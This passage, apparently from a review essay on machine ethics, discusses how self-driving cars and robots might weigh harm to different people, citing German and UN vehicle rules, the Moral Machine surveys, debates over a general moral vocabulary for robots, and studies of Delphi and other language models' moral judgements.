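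Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, keep the theory but deny that a car using it is a moral agent. They say that in ordinary driving the car can satisfy everybody's claim to safety, so it needs a way to rank claims only when a crash or a risky manoeuvre makes them conflict. These situations are hard to separate from ordinary driving, because even when a car passes a cyclist, Geisslinger and colleagues' planner already has to set how much risk the cyclist should bear.

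### What the rules allow

Rule 9 of the 2017 guidelines from the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving covers unavoidable accidents. It forbids "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)", as Evans and colleagues quote it. This would rule out the valences in their example, though perhaps not a distinction between pedestrians and cyclists. The rule also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

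These last two provisions are hard to combine, since a car programmed to injure fewer people will sometimes injure one person to spare five. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish setting a policy from choosing between particular people. A manufacturer that sets a policy in advance can lower the risk for nearly everyone, as in the argument from prior chances. But the car carries out that policy by choosing between the particular people in front of it, so the same code could count as permitted programming or as forbidden offsetting.

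Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving (2021) put requirements for the accident-avoidance system into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, summarises them:

- The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it can't avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must consider how important they are, with human life as the highest priority.
- If it can't avoid harm to human life, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

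The second requirement would make a car hit a parked van rather than a person, much like the ranking that sent the uncrewed aircraft to an empty field. The third prohibits favoring young people. As summarized here, none of the three specifies whether a car may consider how many people it would harm. A lawyer could argue that reducing harm includes reducing the number of victims, or that a statute this careful about human life would include that rule explicitly if it were intended.

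United Nations vehicle regulations are more specific about swerving. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, where the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over. Hölzer lists three conditions for an evasive manoeuvre:

- It must be at least as safe as braking, for the occupants and for other road users.
- It must not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
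- It must not force a vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably hard.

If five people are in the car's lane and one is in the next, the total-harm rule favours swerving, but the second condition forbids it because the car would hit the one person. If the next lane is empty, the car may swerve. The regulation therefore lets the car reduce harm only in ways that don't create a new victim. European Union law makes these UN vehicle regulations binding through Regulation 2018/858.

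Hölzer argues that the German Act and Regulation 157 are both meant to minimise harm. That seems right for most emergencies, but with five people ahead and one to the side, the regulation forbids the manoeuvre that would minimise harm. He also thinks that the difference between Level 3 cars and the more automated Level 4 cars that the Act covers hardly matters in an emergency. Asking the driver to take over is useless moments before a crash, so the car has to decide in both cases.

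### What people say they want

In a 2016 paper reprinted in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan surveyed people about self-driving cars. Participants approved of cars that would save more people even if that meant sacrificing a passenger, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers.

A government could require every self-driving car to save the larger number of people, but the paper warns that this might lead to more deaths by delaying the switch to a safer technology. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some region, self-driving cars would kill 100, and the rule would save five of those 100. If the rule delayed the switch by one year, 900 more people would die, and the rule would take 180 years to save that many. The argument depends on how many buyers the rule would put off. Surveys may not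 show this reliably, because people who say they would avoid such a car haven't had to turn down one that is safer than their own.

In the Moral Machine, an online game built by several of the same researchers, a much larger group of people decided what a car should do. By 2018, the game had collected about 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, players chose between two possible accidents. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age and whether they were crossing legally, and the researchers used statistics to separate the influence of each. Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

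The scenarios gave players no way to say that a factor shouldn't matter. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested whether this affected the results. The study analysed answers from 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in the United Kingdom, about half of whom could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those with the extra option chose to treat men and women equally.

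Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, the Moral Machine's researchers, point out in their reply that whether to save more people was the one question on which equal treatment wasn't the most common answer. They also report data from 585,531 players who, after judging the scenarios, used optional sliders to show how much each factor should matter. Most still favoured saving more lives, though they could put the slider in the middle to show no preference. By contrast, players whose choices had favoured people of high social status tended to show no preference on the status slider.

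Hölzer, who reviews Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's book on self-driving cars, disputes this evidence. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of participants in Bigman and Gray's second study still preferred to save more lives when they could choose equality. Hölzer reads the supplementary data as showing that 81.6% chose equality. But Bigman and Gray write that the second study departed substantially from the first only on whether to favour people who obey the law. A reversal of the preference for saving more lives would have been a much bigger departure, so Paulo and Kirchmair's reading fits the paper better. The raw data are public, so other researchers can check which reading is correct.

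In a third study by Bigman and Gray, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred a car that considered features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered age, gender and status. Participants could not choose a car that ignored the number of people, so the result does not show whether they wanted cars to consider it.

Despite its size, the Moral Machine did not have a representative sample. Players needed internet access and an interest in the game, and few came from African countries. They also chose between deaths that were certain to happen, so their answers may not apply to risks. Someone who would save five people instead of one might not accept a 1% risk to one cyclist to remove a 0.3% risk to each of five passengers, even though this lowers the total risk. Geisslinger and colleagues hope to set their weights through user studies, which would need to cover risks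 like these.

### Whether trolley cases are a good test

Some researchers have used the Moral Machine or similar dilemmas as a benchmark, a set of test cases for scoring a system's answers. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects that this misunderstands what dilemmas are for. Philosophers vary the details of a story until people's intuitions change, then look for an explanation. Foot used the trolley problem to think about abortion without the strong views people already had on it. Such a story supports a conclusion of the form "if you have these intuitions, this principle explains them", and LaCroix thinks it has no correct answer for a machine to match.

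A car can therefore score well by agreeing with most Moral Machine players, which doesn't show that it acts ethically. LaCroix worries that companies could advertise such a score as proof that their cars are ethical. One reply is that public opinion is the best available standard if there are no objective moral facts. LaCroix accepts that the survey would then be the right tool, but says researchers should call the result social acceptability. Evans and colleagues mostly do this already.

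LaCroix goes too far in saying that moral dilemmas have no right answers by design. Foot's argument depends on nearly everyone agreeing that it is wrong to kill a patient for organs. Similarly, a car that would drive onto a crowded pavement to spare its passenger a bruise clearly fails the test. Researchers can also use dilemmas to check whether a car follows the rule its manufacturer says it follows, even if the rule is a bad one. LaCroix himself accepts that dilemmas have proper uses, provided that researchers know what they are measuring.

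Another objection is that trolley cases misdescribe how cars work. In a trolley case, the driver knows how many people are on each track and what will happen to them. In 2018, a self-driving vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the street. According to LaCroix, its software had switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object, and did not account for jaywalkers. A rule for choosing between victims could not have helped her, because the car never reliably classified her as a person.

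Hölzer adds that current systems can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and can't always count people accurately when some are hidden behind others. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are smaller, so a car that ignores age in its decisions may still put children at greater risk.

Hölzer also criticises how companies describe their products. Reports of milestones often omit the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which the system can drive safely. This encourages people to assume that a car that drives itself in one place can do so anywhere. After a fatal crash, the Chinese government told carmakers to stop using "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, though he writes in a personal capacity. He describes safety as the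 industry's undisputed highest value, but a buyer can't learn from that how a particular car divides risk between its passengers and a cyclist.

Paulo and Kirchmair reply that simple cases work like a laboratory, where philosophers can study one moral question without distractions. This is a good defence of trolley cases in philosophy. Hölzer answers that their book also advises lawmakers, who can't leave out probabilities or injuries of different severity.

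He himself recommends that cars brake by default instead of swerving. Swerving is risky because there may be people in the new path whom the car hasn't detected. Suppose the software calculates 0.9 expected serious injuries if the car brakes and 0.6 if it swerves towards one person. If there is a 60% chance that somebody else is hidden behind that person and in equal danger, the correct figure for swerving is 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96, so braking is better. Braking also avoids steering at a bystander to save someone who stepped into the road illegally.

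Braking hard and staying in lane is a sensible default, and it is close to what Regulation 157 already requires. It is less convincing as a way to avoid moral choices. Hard braking can endanger people in the vehicle behind, and sometimes the car could move into an empty lane instead. The rule also applies only once a crash is close. By then, the car has already chosen how fast to drive past a group of children at the kerb, and its speed largely determines how badly they would be hurt if it couldn't stop in time.

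## Why a general moral vocabulary for robots has been considered unrealistic

Geisslinger and colleagues' driving planner defines "harm" using a curve fitted to crash records, based mainly on how abruptly a collision changes someone's speed. This definition is reasonable for a machine that only drives. If a robot in a care home used it, a missed dose of insulin would count as almost no harm. A general moral vocabulary would be a set of terms that a robot could apply correctly on roads, in care homes, and in most other places people go.

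Designers need a moral vocabulary to write the robot's rules, with terms such as "harm", "person" and "consent". The robot may also need words to explain what it did, blame somebody or apologise. It can follow the greater-number rule without being able to talk. Winfield's e-puck kept a robot standing in for a person out of a hole by comparing scores, without using words, but somebody first had to decide what counted as a person and as a fall.

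### What the vocabulary contains

The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz have tried to list what people expect of a morally competent robot. In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), they treated norms and the language for discussing them as a single component. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), they made moral vocabulary a separate component and divided it into three domains. The table applies these domains to a robot that has bumped a bystander on its way to the gate. Most of the example words come from *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017), a review of attempts to build ethical robots.

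| Domain | What it covers | Example words | Use at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms | Norms, and the qualities of people who keep or break them | "fairness", "honesty" | Stating the rule against bumping people |
| Violations | The act and the person who did it | "wrong", "thief" | Classifying the bump as a breach of that rule |
| Responses | Other people's reactions and the violator's own | "blame", "forgive", "justify" | Understanding the bystander's complaint and answering it |

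Small differences between these words matter in conversation. A manager scolds an employee directly but denounces her to other people, and a robot that confused the two could itself cause offence.

Malle and Scheutz proposed starting with a structured set of keywords that software could use to sort the moral words in large collections of text, but they also showed why keywords would not be enough. In one of their examples, Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying, and about 75% of people judge that she did it on purpose. The act is clearly theft if the reader then learns that she was homeless and needed a shirt, but it is a mistake if she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room. The word "steal" fits only the first story, although Sharon makes the same movements in both.

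By the time of *Learning How to Behave* (2019), Malle and Scheutz thought that robots need moral vocabulary mainly for communication, but need to draw on a representation of norms whenever they judge, act or explain themselves. The objections to a general vocabulary also apply to these norms, since a norm that contains the word "harm" is no clearer than the word itself.

### The case against one vocabulary for every setting

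It would take a designer a very long time to write down every norm. In *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), an essay for Robohub, Malle speculates that people know more social and moral norms than they know words in their own language. He suggests picking ten words at random from a dictionary and seeing how many norms come to mind for each. "Door" alone brings to mind knocking, holding it open for the next person, locking it at night and not listening at it.

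The list of norms is long, and which of them apply depends on context. Malle and Scheutz say that people recognise a context from the place, the time, the roles and relationships of the people present, and what those people are trying to do. A robot that distinguished 10 kinds of place, 4 times of day, 10 roles, 5 relationships and 10 joint tasks could meet 20,000 combinations. Many would share the same norms, but the designer would have to work out which. People don't need such a list because they generalise from the cases they have seen. The number of combinations is therefore a much weaker objection to having a robot learn norms than to writing them all down.

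Norms also change. People keep up by noticing what others expect and punish, and how reliably they conform. A robot that shook hands with every visitor to a clinic would have been polite in 2019, but in 2020 it could have spread COVID-19.

Even a complete and current list of norms would not settle what the robot should do when two of them conflict, because their order of importance varies. In a care home, a resident who asks about her test results should get an honest answer, even if it upsets her. If she asks whether her singing was any good, kindness matters more than accuracy. Any fixed ranking of honesty and kindness is wrong in one of these cases. The designer could split honesty into two norms, one for medical facts and one for singing, but that makes the list even longer.

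Cultures also disagree about norms, so it is unclear whose norms a robot should have. Malle answers that it should learn the norms of its community, as a newborn does. This is a good answer for a care home whose residents all come from the same town, but it gives less guidance to a robot outside a railway station, where the two people walking towards the hole may have grown up on different continents.

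The next difficulty is connecting the words to what the robot can detect. Charisi and colleagues point out that there are many ways to turn continuous sensor readings into the yes-or-no statements that rules need. The choice can determine whom the robot helps. For example, three people might be 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4 metres from one end of the hole, and two others half a metre from the other end. If "in danger" means within one metre, one person is in danger at the first end and two are at the second. If it means within 1.5 metres, the counts are three and two. A robot that goes where more people are in danger would therefore go to opposite ends under the two definitions.

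Some moral terms don't correspond to anything a sensor could measure. Sharkey reports an example from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who criticised a proposal for a component that would stop military robots from taking forbidden actions. The rules of engagement for Kosovo let soldiers use minimum force against someone who was unlawfully committing, or about to commit, an act that endangered life, if there was no other way to prevent it. To apply this rule, a robot would have to know what the person intended, what the law allowed and whether the act could be prevented another way. Sharkey raises the same problem with Asimov's first law, asking how a robot could recognise harm, which includes psychological trauma as well as injury.

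Moral theorists also disagree about what moral terms mean. The Andersons counted notifying an overseer as a violation of a patient's autonomy, while Hooker and Kim denied this. Letting a machine learn from cases doesn't avoid such disputes, because somebody has to choose which features of each case it receives. A system that receives only the consequences of each action, for example, can't learn that motives matter. Charisi and colleagues argue that this choice of features is already partly a choice of moral theory.

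Finally, moral terms rely on a lot of common sense. Charisi and colleagues cite a problem called Cake or Death, in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. People can answer this without a moral theory, but a program built from written rules lacks the background knowledge unless somebody supplies it. A richer formal language can express more of that knowledge, but it also slows the reasoning. Stenseke also gives semantics as one reason for concluding that perfect moral machines are impossible.

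### "Harm" in surgery, elder care and traffic

The word "harm" illustrates these difficulties. The table gives three definitions, each of which would work in one setting, and shows how each fares in the other two.

| Definition of harm | In surgery | In elder care | In traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| An abrupt change of speed in a collision | Misses a severed artery | Misses a skipped dose and a week of loneliness | Works for most crash injuries |
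| Damage to the body beyond what the patient agreed to | Works for most surgical errors | Misses distress and neglect that leave no mark | Covers injuries, but the car can't measure tissue damage in advance |
| A drop below the person's usual health and comfort | Counts a successful operation as harm until the patient recovers | Works for most of what can go wrong | The car doesn't know what is usual for a stranger |

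A more abstract definition, such as "a setback to a person's interests", would fit all three settings, but sensors can't detect interests. The designer would have to specify which measurements indicate a setback in an operating theatre, in a care home and on a road, and would then have three definitions again. Most of the difficulty lies in applying general terms to each setting, which is the main reason to think that a general vocabulary doesn't save the designer much work.

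The definition of harm also affects any rule that counts people. At night in the care home, a resident is lying on the floor after falling out of bed, bruised but in no danger. The robot can sound an alarm, which will help her but wake three others. If a loss of comfort counts as harm, the alarm harms three people and silence harms one, so the head-count rule keeps the robot silent. If only bodily damage counts, the alarm harms none of the three, and the same rule has the robot sound it.

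### How strong a claim researchers have made

Charisi and colleagues state the sceptical view most directly, writing that general guidelines, or even single terms, are "only (if at all) implementable in a reduced way", meaning with one preferably clear interpretation. No designer can anticipate every meaning an abstract term can have in different contexts. Their claim is about symbolic methods, in which people write the rules and definitions in a formal language. They think these methods work best in limited domains with predictable decisions.

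Malle and Scheutz agree in *Learning How to Behave* that programming the whole network of human norms in advance is impossible, but they conclude that robots need better ways to learn norms, not that robots can't have them. In their 2015 paper, they wrote that a robot should be able to know which norms apply in which context, learn new ones, and adjust their order. They thought all three abilities were within reach of the AI of the time, especially in a manageable set of contexts such as elderly home care.

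In 2016, Scheutz and his colleague Thomas Arnold gave a different reason for limiting the vocabulary, in a passage quoted in *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018). They argued that robots will have particular jobs before they become general actors in society, so designers should work out what moral competence each job requires instead of seeking "a universal sense of 'morality'". On this view, a general vocabulary is not needed yet, whether or not it is possible.

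The argument from limited roles becomes weaker as robots become more useful. A robot arm in a factory has a narrow job, but a household robot might cook dinner, watch a toddler and help a grandparent out of the bath on the same evening. Each task has its own standards for touching people, obeying them and keeping their secrets. Even a pavement robot passes schools, hospitals and bars.

### Narrower alternatives

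One alternative is to give each robot only the norms of its own workplace. Malle gives the example of an elder-care robot that would have the norms for a senior home but few of those for a kindergarten, which it wouldn't need. A care robot that distinguished 3 places, 2 times of day, 3 roles, 2 relationships and 4 tasks would face only 144 combinations, which a team could plausibly review one at a time. The robot would still need a way to detect situations its norms don't cover, such as a visit from a resident's grandchildren.

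Robots could also learn norms from people. Malle describes two ways in which children do this and thinks robots could copy both:

1. The child notices regularities in what people do. When somebody departs from the usual pattern, the child sees how strongly others react. A severe reaction marks a strict rule, and a mild one marks a habit that people keep for convenience.
2. Adults tell or show the child what to do. This covers norms that the child could not pick up by watching, such as those for situations it has never been in, or norms against acts that nobody around it commits.

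Malle suggests using films and television to give a robot enough examples of the first kind without raising it in a family. People would help label what happens. But films overrepresent car chases and murders, and audiences often cheer them. Instruction is also difficult, since a robot has to learn that "don't touch that" applies to the hot pan and perhaps not to the cold one.

Sharkey describes a small system, built by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, that learns from stories. They asked people online to write about someone who needs a drug to cure an illness and then has to return home. The software learned from these stories which events can follow which. It then rewarded a simulated agent for each action that came next in an accepted sequence and penalised it for any other. The agent learned to get the drug legitimately instead of stealing it.

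The agent in this system has no concept of theft, because stealing is just a departure from the script. If none of the stories mentioned a customer collapsing in the pharmacy, an agent that stopped to help one would also be penalized. Riedl and Harrison hoped that using all the stories of a culture would solve such problems. Sharkey doubts that anyone knows the method would scale up, because the published version covers one scenario and relies on people to set it up.

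Another proposal, the ethicist Oliver Bendel's morality menu, would let users switch a machine's moral rules on or off. One version has nine switches for a chatbot, such as whether it compliments or threatens the user, which allow 512 different settings. Robophilosophy's *The MOML Project* describes a related thesis by Simon Giller, who designed a morality markup language, a standard XML format for passing a person's moral rules to an autonomous machine.

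Such a format could save work, because a user could write the rules once and load them into several machines. But it standardises how people write rules without defining the words in them. Giller suggests that future projects could develop a controlled vocabulary to define the terms. Until then, a vacuum cleaner and a care robot could load the same rule against disturbing people and interpret it differently. A personal menu is also a poor way to decide how a robot should treat strangers, because an owner's choice to switch off concern for bystanders does not give those bystanders a reason to accept it.

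Charisi and colleagues suggest combining programmed rules with learning. A robot could follow fixed rules wherever somebody might die and learn its owner's preferences about privacy or independence. Or it could learn to recognise the ethical implications of its actions and then apply a programmed ethical theory. The second design suits the greater-number rule, because the robot could use what it has learned to estimate who would get hurt, then choose using a short, explicit formula. In 2017, they knew of no working system that did either.

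### Delphi

The debate up to this point mostly concerned vocabularies that people would write by hand or teach a robot case by case. Language models acquire moral words along with all the others as they learn to predict text from very large collections of it. Delphi, a model built to give moral judgements, was an early test of how far such learning extends. The Allen Institute for AI put a demonstration online on 14 October 2021, and social media users began posting its answers almost immediately, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022).

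In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi, a system that gives a short verdict on a situation a user types in. They started with UNICORN, a language model that specialised in common-sense questions and was based on a Google model with 11 billion parameters. They then trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations. Crowdworkers, mostly educated white Americans, supplied these judgements.

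Delphi can change its verdict sensibly when only a word or two changes. It classes killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It also classes throwing a ball as okay, throwing a metal ball as dangerous, and throwing a meat ball as rude, although nobody had written a definition of "dangerous" or "rude" for it to apply.

Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8% of the examples that the researchers had held back from training. GPT-4 scored 79.5%, but it is now several generations old, so the gap doesn't show how current models would do. The comparison also favoured Delphi because it had been trained on the same kinds of question and answer. GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when the researchers put some examples in its prompt, which suggests that much of its disadvantage came from prompts that didn't make clear what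 sort of answer they wanted.

Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with only 0.1% of the training examples and 93.2% with all of them. Most of what it needed was apparently already in the language model. This is evidence against the idea that a machine needs something like a childhood to acquire moral vocabulary, at least when it only has to judge short sentences.

Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi has limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. They recommend combining judgements learned from people with principles imposed from above. The philosopher John Rawls likewise argued that moral theory has to work from both judgements and principles.

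### The objections to Delphi

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that a system like Delphi is unsafe however accurate it becomes. Some of their objections concern language. One of Delphi's examples involves "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", which could mean using a cheeseburger as the weapon or stabbing someone who has a cheeseburger. Delphi's judgements also mix different subjects. It classes drinking soy milk as bad for someone with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and tells Mormons not to drink coffee, presumably because of their church's rules. The word "should" is ambiguous too, since "should I do my homework?" can be a question about what I want, what would help me reach my goals, or what the rules require.

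These objections apply less to newer language models, which accept long descriptions and can generate questions about the user's intended meaning, whereas Delphi received one short line and returned a verdict. Talat and colleagues' other objections don't depend on the length of the input.

Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi can at best reproduce what the people it learned from judged at the time. Much of its training material came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Talat and colleagues argue that ethics is a continuing process of debate and dissent, so an average of people's present opinions can't replace it.

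Combining many people's opinions can also produce a set of judgements that no sensible person would hold. In this example, three people judge three statements about the gate.

| Statement | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumping a bystander harms them | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A robot must never harm a bystander to help someone else | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A robot may bump a bystander to close the gate | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

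Each person's views are consistent. Ann thinks that bumping people is harm and that harm is forbidden, so she opposes it. Ben agrees that bumping is harm but allows some harm, and Cleo forbids harm but doesn't think a bump is harm, so both allow bumping. But the majority views are inconsistent, because most of the three believe that bumping is harm, that the robot must never do harm, and that the robot may bump people. A model could match the majority on every statement, score 100%, and still have no coherent rule for the robot to follow. The problem resembles the circle in the majority vote over three options, except that here people vote on statements.

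Talat and colleagues also reject the claim that Delphi is purely descriptive. They argue that a system which returns "it's wrong" is making a moral judgement, whatever its builders call it. In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi more carefully, as a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants, and say they don't necessarily endorse the judgements in its training data. This label is fair for a research tool, but it stops being accurate once a robot acts on the output, because a prediction about American crowdworkers then serves as an instruction. Delphi also can't be held responsible for the result, so someone else has to be.

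### Language models and the greater number

The Delphi results concern everyday conduct and provide little evidence about whether language models would favour the larger group. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) addresses this question more directly. The researchers gave language models standard dilemmas in which harming one person would save several, and compared the models' answers alone and in groups. In some dilemmas the harm was personal, such as pushing one person by hand to save five, and in others it was indirect or mechanical. The researchers used non-moral scenarios as a baseline to account for the models' general habits in answering questions.

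Groups of models shifted towards accepting harm to one person to benefit more people. The researchers took this idea from experiments on people, who show a similar "utilitarian boost" when they discuss dilemmas together. If a manufacturer has three models deliberate instead of one, hoping for a more careful decision, the robot may be more likely to sacrifice someone, and bystanders would have no way of knowing which arrangement it used.

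This research uses "utilitarian" loosely. When the harm to each person at risk is death, the total-harm rule and the head-count rule both favour saving the larger group, so a model's answer doesn't reveal which rule it follows, if either. A better test would include cases like the broken leg and the two twisted ankles. It would also vary the number of people, because a model that sacrifices one person to save five might not do so to save two.

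Instructions about character also affect models' moral judgements. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) gave models personas with traits such as age, nationality or political outlook, and asked them to judge everyday conflicts. Political ideology and personality had the strongest and most consistent effects. Models given a 60-year-old persona tended to blame the person narrating the conflict more. All but one of the models blamed the narrator more than people did.

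The personas changed how much the models blamed the narrator, but not whether they did. Even a change of degree can reverse a decision when a robot adds scores together. If a model supplied the harm scores at the gate, and changing its persona raised the score for a bump from 4 to 6, the robot would let the walker fall instead of bumping two bystanders. The study measured blame, not harm scores, so this is only a reason to test for the effect.

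Changes of wording and language need the same kind of test. "Leave the gate open" and "let her fall" describe the same option, and a robot shouldn't choose differently when a programmer replaces one phrase with the other or translates the prompt into Spanish. Small inconsistencies would add up in a system that decides repeatedly. If a model gave an unusual answer 5% of the time, and the robot consulted it every half second for 10 seconds, there would be about a 64% chance of at least one unusual answer among the 20, assuming the errors were independent. The robot might then turn back halfway to the gate, much as the e-puck turned back between its two stand-ins.

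### From words to scenes

Using moral words fluently, judging consistently, and applying the words correctly to the situation a robot faces are three different abilities. Language models clearly have the first. They can explain, accuse and apologise in any setting, which removes one old reason for thinking a robot would need a separate vocabulary for each job.

Some philosophers think fluency will never be enough for moral conversation. *Why machines cannot be moral* argues that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life history of the person making it, so a machine could offer only a "shallow simulacrum of ethics". This seems right for apologies. A person who apologises for breaking your leg takes responsibility and usually feels bad about it, while a robot that produces the same sentence does neither. The argument is much less convincing for explanations. An explanation such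 as "The robot detected three people in the way and gave each a score of 4" can be true and useful whoever produces it, if it matches what the software did.

The evidence on consistency is less favourable, as the effects of groups and personas show. Testing has also been narrow. Aaron Snoswell, Daniel Kilov and Seth Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models, and they warn that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements on carefully curated scenarios.

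A curated scenario leaves out much of a robot's task. When a model reads that three bystanders are blocking the path to a gate, someone has already found the people, counted them and decided that they matter. A robot has to do this from its sensor data, and the car that killed Elaine Herzberg failed at this stage. A camera outside the shop would record the same images of Sharon whether she was stealing or had forgotten to take off the T-shirt. Malle and Scheutz also expected the relevant event to be harder to pick out of a visual scene than out of a sentence, because a scene contains so much else. They thought contextual cues might be easier to find, especially if the robot only had to handle the places where it would work, such as a hospital room.

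People don't always do what they say they would. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment by Kathryn Francis and colleagues in which participants resolved moral dilemmas differently when they acted in virtual reality than when they read a text. A robot run by a language model can also fail to do what the model says. For example, the model might produce the instruction to close the gate, while a separate safety controller, which forbids contact with people, keeps the robot still. The log would then contain a good justification for an action the robot never took. Testers therefore need to record both the model's answers and the robot's movements and compare them.

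The claim about written definitions has held up best among the older claims. Charisi and colleagues said that a designer can implement a moral term only in a reduced form, with one interpretation. Language models can use the word "harm" sensibly in text, but this doesn't refute the claim, because nobody has written such a definition into them. It does contradict the expectation that a machine's moral language would stay confined to whatever its designers had prepared it for.

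The lack of a definition makes it hard to check the robot. In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) prefer verification to comparing a machine's answers with people's. They also want the system to represent its norm-based decisions explicitly. A designer could partly meet this standard by using a language model only to fill in a table that lists the people present and scores the injury each would suffer under each option. A short program that engineers have verified would then add up the scores and choose an option.

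The designer would have to specify for the model what counts as an injury on a pavement, and write different instructions for a care home. As with the consequence engine, a proof about the program would not show that the table was accurate.
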